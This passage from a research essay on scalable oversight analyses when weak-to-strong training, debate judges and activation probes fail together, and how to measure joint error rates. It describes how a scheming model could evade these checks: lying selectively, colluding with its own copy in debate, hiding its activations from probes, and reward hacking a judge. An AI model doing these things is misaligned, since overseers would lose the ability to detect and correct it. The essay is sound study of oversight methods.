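Judges have a related bias. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The judges read no debates, and an opponent might have pointed out some of the errors they missed,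 but not if it had the same false beliefs.

### The same checkable questions

A team can train its student, judge and probe only on programs short enough to check, but then has to rely on all three for programs that are too long. Suppose every backdoor in the short programs sits in a single function, because the reviewers can't recognize one spread across several files. The student, a judge trained on the reviewers' verdicts and a probe trained on their labels can all learn to look for a suspicious function. All three might then miss a backdoor spread across forty files. The team's tests would give no warning, because all three methods would do well on the short programs.

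Debate depends less on earlier examples than the other methods do. A debater can describe a kind of backdoor that the judge has never seen, and a judge who can follow the explanation doesn't need earlier examples of that backdoor. Contrast-consistent search also avoids training labels, but the team still needs some known answers to set it up.

The checkable questions also determine how far the team trusts each method. If all three score 95% on short programs, the team may expect similar scores on long ones, and could be wrong about all three at once. Using different training questions for each method would help somewhat. For example, a probe trained only on number comparisons can't have learned a shortcut about suspicious functions. But number comparisons and short programs are both easy, so two methods trained on them could still both fail because the real question takes many more steps.

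### A salient non-truth feature

If most of the safe programs in the training set contain a comment from a respected engineer, the weak supervisor may learn to rely on the comment instead of the code. Would the student and the probe then rely on the comment too? Awano and Suzuki's theory suggests an answer, although it doesn't deal with probes.

In their model, the correct reward for an input x is a sum over several tasks, and each task depends on a single direction θ:

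r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + …

The weak model specializes in one task, so its neurons already point almost exactly in that task's direction. The strong model starts from the s-dimensional subspace that pretraining supplied. Training on the weak model's outputs turns a constant fraction of the strong model's neurons for the task toward the same direction. The number of steps this takes grows roughly as s^1.5. In a simulation with s = 128, neurons that started sufficiently aligned reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

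The proof does not require the direction to represent truth. It would also apply to a weak model that had specialized in the engineer's comment, provided the strong model had a suitable subspace for such comments. Training a probe on the same weak labels would yield the direction that best predicts them, which would probably represent the comment too. The probe's agreement with the student would then be no evidence that the program is safe.

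A probe trained on other data could still expose the error if the student kept a separate representation of the truth. Awano and Suzuki prove that, in their version of weak-to-strong training, the directions for other tasks stay almost unchanged as long as enough neurons serve those tasks. They also prove that ordinary finetuning can overwrite a direction that resembles the target. In their simulation of two tasks whose directions had an inner product of 0.3, the second task's neurons still had an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction after weak-to-strong training. After ordinary finetuning, those neurons had shifted toward the first task's direction, with an alignment of about 0.8.

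The guarantee doesn't extend to the student models that Burns and colleagues trained on a fixed set of examples. In Awano and Suzuki's version, the strong model generates its own training inputs and the weak model's outputs go through a nonlinear transformation. Their proofs also cover only two-layer networks with idealized inputs. Researchers could plant a feature such as the engineer's comment in the weak labels, train a student language model on them, and test whether probes trained on unrelated facts still detect the truth in the student's activations.

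In a debate, the opponent can object that the engineer's comment proves nothing about the code, and the judge can then ignore the comment. This objection works less well if the judge was trained on verdicts from readers who trusted such comments, because the judge may have learned the same feature as the student.

### Human error in the labels

Reviewers pass their mistakes to the student through its training labels and to a trained judge through the verdicts it learns from. If the same people supply the labels and the verdicts, a type of backdoor that fools them can mislead both models, and the judge will then tend to approve the student's errors. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because both models can learn them.

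*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves an extreme version of this. It calls a model robustly capable if the model earns the highest possible expected reward however circumstances change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. This extends the idea of the human simulator to evaluators that aren't people. Real models fall short of this ideal, so the theorem doesn't show how closely they would imitate their evaluators.

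Probes are the easiest of the three methods to protect from this cause, because they don't need labels for questions that confuse people. For the other two methods, the team could use one group of people to label programs and another to judge debates, so that mistakes peculiar to one group wouldn't affect both methods. But Knight and Leveson's programmers, working separately, often made the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and two groups of reviewers probably would too.

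### A limit on training from feedback

Even perfect labels would not guarantee an honest model. Friedl and colleagues also consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. During training, an honest model and an evaluation simulator earn the same reward, just as the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on correctly labelled programs. If training selects models only by reward, it may produce either one.

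The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome. The word "impossibility" in the title refers to a guarantee, so training could still produce an honest model in practice. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The reward depends only on things the developers can observe.
- Training has no preference among models that are robustly capable on the training data.
- The developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
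- The model makes no mistakes about what it observes directly.

The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the model's answer affect only its reward and that no single policy be best in all circumstances.

The second assumption in the list is the most doubtful for real systems. Gradient descent reaches some solutions more easily than others, and weak-to-strong elicitation depends on this. Its advocates hope that a pretrained model can learn the truth more easily than it can learn its reviewers' mistakes. The theorem allows this, but correct labels can't distinguish the two kinds of model, so any support for the hope has to come from how training works.

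The theorem applies most directly to weak-to-strong training, because the student learns from labels on its answers. The confidence loss adds the student's own predictions, but these are also behaviour. A team could avoid the theorem's conclusion only by showing that this extra term makes training favour honest models.

The theorem doesn't directly cover debate, because its proof concerns one model with one evaluator and debate is a game between two models. But similar reasoning applies to a model that learns its answers from debate verdicts. If the judge would err on some kind of debate that training didn't include, a model that says whatever the judge would accept could earn the same training reward as an honest one. Debate can make such cases rarer by helping the judge, but it restores the guarantee only if it eliminates them.

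The theorem doesn't apply to a probe that reads a finished model, because the team isn't using the probe to choose a model by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as one direction for future work. But fitting the probe raises a similar ambiguity. On short programs that reviewers judge correctly, "this is safe" and "reviewers would call this safe" have the same labels, so a probe could learn either. Unlike with a single student, the team could train many probes with little compute, all fitting the short programs, then look for long programs on which they disagree and send those to experts.

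### A model that deliberately misreports

A model trying to hide a backdoor could defeat weak-to-strong training and debate by controlling what it says. As the student, it could reproduce the weak labels during training and withhold its knowledge of the long program. As a debater, it could avoid the argument that would reveal the backdoor, and so could an opponent that is a copy with the same aim. The copies wouldn't have to communicate, because the same model is likely to make the same choice on both sides of the debate. An opponent from another developer would have less reason to cooperate.

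A lying model would have to change its activations as well as its words to defeat a probe. Some models in *The Obfuscation Atlas* learned to do this, but only after training against a detector. The probe therefore seems the least likely of the three methods to fail together with the others when a model lies.

Dung and Mai reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect debate to uncover deception, but they expect a model that becomes deceptive early to evade representation engineering. They argue that researchers apply representation engineering only after the model has developed its capabilities, so a deceptive model could already be able to resist it. A model that has never had to hide its activations may not have that ability. The ability becomes more likely if the team uses the probe's scores in training or keeps rejecting models until one passes.

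A deceptive model can also answer every checkable question correctly and lie only about the million-line program. A shared false belief or a misleading feature will usually cause some errors on checkable questions too, so the team has a chance of noticing them. The team can therefore infer little about whether the three methods would all miss the same lie from how often they all miss the same honest mistake.

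## Measuring whether the checks fail together

To measure whether the checks fail together, a team has to run the student, the debate judge and the probe on wrong answers and count how often all three approve the same one. Nobody appears to have published such a count for these three methods. The hard parts are finding enough answers that the team knows are wrong and deciding how actively the model should try to get them past the checks.

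### The conditional error rate

Suppose a debate judge and a probe check the same 1,000 wrong answers, and each accepts 100 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 10 | 60 |
| Only the judge accepts | 90 | 40 |
| Only the probe accepts | 90 | 40 |
| Neither accepts | 810 | 860 |

A team that tested one check at a time would find the same 10% error rate everywhere. The columns differ in how often the probe accepts a wrong answer that the judge has already accepted:

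P(probe accepts | answer is wrong and judge accepts)

With independent errors, this conditional error rate is 10/100 = 10%, the same as the probe's overall rate. With shared errors, it is 60%, so the probe stops only 40 of the 100 errors that got past the judge, instead of 90. If the student wrote the answers, it has in effect already accepted them all, so the team starts from the student's mistakes and counts how many both the judge and the probe let through.

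With three or more checks, the team should count joint failures directly rather than infer them from pairwise correlations. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 language models on 330 open-ended math problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 could also be errors in the answer key, which would cause every model to be marked wrong.

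Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item. The fact that some items are hard for every judge seems to explain little of this. Sorting the items into three levels of difficulty accounted for 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, and using ten levels accounted for 14%.

Product names are a poor guide to which models fail together. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. A team that used one as debater and the other as judge would have had almost no independent check.

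The count also depends on what the methods produce. If they only judge whether a program is safe, two wrong verdicts always match. If they give open answers, two methods can be wrong in different ways, and the team will see from their disagreement that something is wrong. Tieman and Markou's score combines how often two models fail together with how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. A team checking open answers should record these two rates separately.

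### Designing the test

The test needs a domain where the team can obtain correct answers but hide them from its overseers. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the model is more capable than the overseers but less capable than the experts or tests that settle the answers. For the three methods, it could go as follows:

1. The team picks questions that an outside source can settle, such as programs with hidden tests, and hides the results from everyone who labels, judges or tunes.
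2. It trains the student, the judge and the probe with only the labels and easy questions it would have in real use. It fixes the probe's layer and threshold before anyone opens the answer key.
3. It runs the methods separately. The judge doesn't see the probe's score, and nobody adjusts the probe after reading the debates.
4. It opens the key, keeps the wrong answers, and records which methods accepted each one.
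5. It repeats the count for each type of error, because a low average can hide one kind of backdoor that all three methods miss.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, when judges give scores, a team can't replace the answer key by studying how much the judges disagree. If every judge overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better and no judge had overrated it. Detecting shared error therefore requires outside information about quality.

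The outside information has to be accurate. If the key marks a right answer as wrong and all three methods accept it, the team will record a joint failure that never happened. Suppose the strong model gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,500 are right, and the key marks 0.5% of the right ones, about 42, as wrong. If each method independently accepts 90% of right answers, all three will accept about 31 of the 42. The team would then measure a joint failure rate of around 2% even if its methods never failed together. Elasky and colleagues found possible faults in more than half of one coding benchmark, so 0.5% is optimistic. But joint failures are few enough for experts to recheck each one by hand.

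Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in any measure of quality looks exactly like an error shared by all judges. They propose comparing the judges with two measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact test and a separate model. Two such measures are hard to find in practice. They tried two learned measures, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one must have measured quality poorly there.

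### How many wrong answers the test needs

Suppose the team wants to claim that fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000 gets past all three methods. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no joint failure among n wrong answers would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

With p = 0.001, n is about 3,000. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for drug side effects. If none of n trial participants has a given side effect, the upper 95% limit on its rate is 3/n, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*.

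Only wrong answers count towards the 3,000, so if the strong model is right 85% of the time, the team needs about 20,000 questions. One joint failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 wrong answers, and two raise it to about 6,300. The team could save effort by planting errors, but errors written by people or by a weaker model may be easier to catch than the strong model's own.

Even excellent checks can fail this test. Three independent methods that each accept 10% of wrong answers would all accept the same wrong answer at a rate of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. They would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 wrong answers without a joint failure. For the methods to have a good chance of passing, their true joint failure rate has to be well below the claimed rate. At a true rate of one in 10,000, they would pass 74% of the time.

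Detecting strong dependence between two checks takes far fewer answers. At a 10% error rate, the judge would accept about 30 of 300 wrong answers. The probe would accept about 3 of those 30 if its conditional error rate were 10%, and about 18 if it were 60%. A small team can therefore discover that its checks share a serious weakness, but it needs a much larger experiment to show that they almost never fail together.

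The formula assumes the wrong answers are independent samples of the kind of question the team will face. Three thousand variations on thirty faulty programs would give the team much less information than 3,000 different programs. If the test programs are short, the result applies only to short programs.

### Cooperative models and sabotaged models

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate weak-to-strong methods, methods such as debate, and hybrids of the two in the same way. They propose one setting which assumes that even the most capable models aren't scheming, meaning that they aren't trying to defeat the evaluation, and another which assumes that they are, in whatever way most damages the method under test.

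The sandwiching experiment is the setting without scheming. A weaker language model can stand in for the human overseer, and it is the only model the team may train on correct labels for questions like those in the test. Within that limit, the team does everything it can to get good answers. Counting joint errors here measures how often the methods make the same mistakes when no model is scheming.

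In the scheming setting, a red team produces altered copies of the strong model that try to undermine the method. A blue team must then show that its method still works with these copies. Radhakrishnan and colleagues borrowed the idea from AI control, a line of research on safeguards that hold even when a model works against them. In this setting, the joint error count would measure how many deliberate lies get past every check.

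*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a mild test of this kind that changed only the prompts. The researchers told the solver to give wrong answers but rewarded it, as usual, for convincing the judge. Its accuracy recovered during training to about the same peak as with a normal prompt. But a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. A serious red team would train the model to deceive, so that rewards for good answers wouldn't remove the deception so easily.

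Radhakrishnan and colleagues think the scheming setting is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong techniques, including those that analyse a model's internals. The red team can counter these techniques only if it is allowed to reshape the model's internals. But a real scheming model probably couldn't rearrange its own activations the way a red team with access to the weights could. A probe might therefore fail the test and still catch a real scheming model.

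This objection is strongest for a probe that is not used in training. If the team rewards the model for satisfying the probe, training can change the model's internals, as it did for some models in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. A team could run the red-team test twice. Letting the red team train only on the model's answers would give a result more relevant to a probe kept out of training. Letting it also train against the probe would give a result more relevant to a probe used as a reward.

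The other objection concerns weak-to-strong training itself. Control evaluations assume that researchers will learn little about which solutions training tends to favour, but weak-to-strong research depends on learning this. A red team installs a bad generalization, so the method has nothing left to influence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques work on scheming models, though they don't consider the problem fatal.

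A comment published with the post goes further, expecting that no weak-to-strong technique can look good under this kind of evaluation, while some forms of scalable oversight can. The commenter would therefore rely on scalable oversight for models that misbehave only when they think nobody can evaluate them. This seems right for a student trained only on weak labels, because those labels contain nothing to discourage lies on questions people can't check. When methods are combined, the student's agreement should therefore count for very little in the scheming setting, and the joint error rate that matters is that of the judge and the probe.

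### Hard questions that people can check

Both settings need known answers, and the questions people care about most don't have them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hope to find substitutes that are just as hard. They point out that questions people can't check aren't necessarily harder than those they can. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as research on AI safety, and people may be better at it only because they have spent more time on it. (They add that they don't know cryptography well.)

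If so, a team could use reliable labels to train its models on such a domain, then rely on them to generalize to another subject instead of to harder questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect generalizing across subjects to be easier, at least between neighbouring fields, but would be less optimistic about going from cryptography to population ethics. The team could also run the joint error test in the checkable domain on the models it plans to use, so it wouldn't have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

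The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that a model can probably tell the checkable domain from the one that matters, so a scheming model could lie only in the second. The joint error rate would then be accurate for cryptography but not for the million-line program. Software offers a partial way around this. Flaws in real programs sometimes come to light years later, so a team could test its methods on the old version. The team would have to use flaws discovered after the model's training data ended, because the model might remember earlier ones.

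### What happens to a check during training

A joint error rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. Training favours whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the check happens to accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, followed a judge through this process. The researchers measured how well its verdicts matched the correct ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

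MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. Accuracy would be misleading here because, if 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly every answer and picks its few rejections at random is about 75% accurate, though its MCC is close to 0.

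When the solver trained without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic in training, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver kept its peak accuracy. The researchers consider this stability more important than the modest gain in peak accuracy, which gives a PGR of 45%. A team without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it can't know when to stop training.

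The evidence comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on correct labels. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same question as independent. They also note that concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, on an easier dataset, found that debate improved accuracy while the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

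The critic slowed the judge's decline but didn't always stop it. When the judge was weakened by removing its hidden reasoning and most of its word allowance, its MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one critique, and slowest when the solver could also rebut the critique. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC fell about as fast as the normal judge's did with one critique, though it started lower. Rebuttals therefore seem to help weak judges, although they added nothing for the normal one.

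In terms of the conditional error rate, training raises the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If that share reaches 90%, the judge's approval gives almost no information about whether an answer is true. Whether a probe still helps depends on which wrong answers are left. The probe may be unaffected if the solver has learned to impersonate the judge, but if the solver has learned to state popular misconceptions, the probe may accept them too.

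Afrin and Shihab work out how much a set of judges can be exploited in a simpler case, where a system generates K candidate responses and picks the one with the highest average score. Let v be the variance of the judges' average error across responses. (Strictly, the theorem uses a slightly stronger condition on how often large errors occur.) Apart from errors that affect all responses to a question equally, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

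√(2v × ln K)

Averaging over more judges lowers v, but never below the variance of their shared error. The table applies the formula to judges whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Judges | Best of 32 responses | Best of 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Four, independent | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| Four, correlation 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| Unlimited number, correlation 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.63 |

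If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited panel choosing among 1,000 responses has the same upper bound on overstatement as one judge choosing among 32. The actual overstatement may be smaller. Training by gradient descent also differs from picking the highest-scoring response. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that adapt as they go, but only if the judges' errors stay equally well behaved at every step, and training tends to undermine that condition.

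Their experiments with real models agree with the general picture. A panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In a test on 120 school math problems, five judges chose among 32 answers from a very small model. The full panel picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But it picked a right answer for only 10% of problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including a penalty for disagreement, did no better than the plain average.

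Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate that would limit the damage from such a search, using pairs of answers with known quality. With 80 pairs, the certificate was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs, compared with the 3,000 wrong answers in the simpler test.

### Keeping one check out of training

A team with three checks can use all three as rewards, or use two and hold out the third to test the result. Using all three gives the model more information about what the team wants. But it leaves the team with no held-out check, and any remaining wrong answers are likely to satisfy all three.

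Suppose 30% of training runs produce a model that reports honestly, and a probe passes 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. If the team keeps the probe out of training, the probability that a model which passes is honest is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 79%

If the team trains against the probe until every model passes, passing is no longer evidence of anything. The probability of honesty is then simply the share of runs that turn out honest. Training against the probe is worth it only if it raises that share from 30% to more than 79%. It might, if the probe's signal arrives early enough to shape what the model learns. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, while acknowledging that this also partly rewards bad behaviour that is better hidden. ("CoT" is the chain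 of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.)

With the probe kept out, only 34% of runs pass, so the team has to train about three models on average to get one it can use, which is expensive for frontier models. The 79% also assumes that after each failure the team trains a new model instead of patching the failed one. If all the runs share a flaw, such as the same misleading data, one failure suggests that the next model will probably be dishonest too.

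Keeping a check out of training also takes discipline. Anthropic meant to keep its models' chains of thought out of training so that they would remain useful evidence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how this failed more than once, and argues that such mistakes will matter more as developers come to depend on safety evaluations. Discipline may not be enough, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that training on a model's outputs alone can make its reasoning look safer than it is.

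Of the three methods, the probe is the natural one to hold back from training. Weak-to-strong elicitation is itself a way of training, and debate seems to work better when it is part of training. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a critic that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. But with debate included, the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, only about half of each batch taught the model to solve problems, and reaching peak accuracy took more steps. Using separate models for the solver and critic would also have doubled the memory needed.

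A probe takes little compute, so a team can reserve it for testing. But the student's activations change during training, and the probe may get worse even if nobody rewards the model for satisfying it. The team can check for this by saving copies of the model at several points in training and measuring the conditional error rate on each. If the probe accepts 10% of the judge's errors at the start and 40% at the end, the team has to use the 40% figure.
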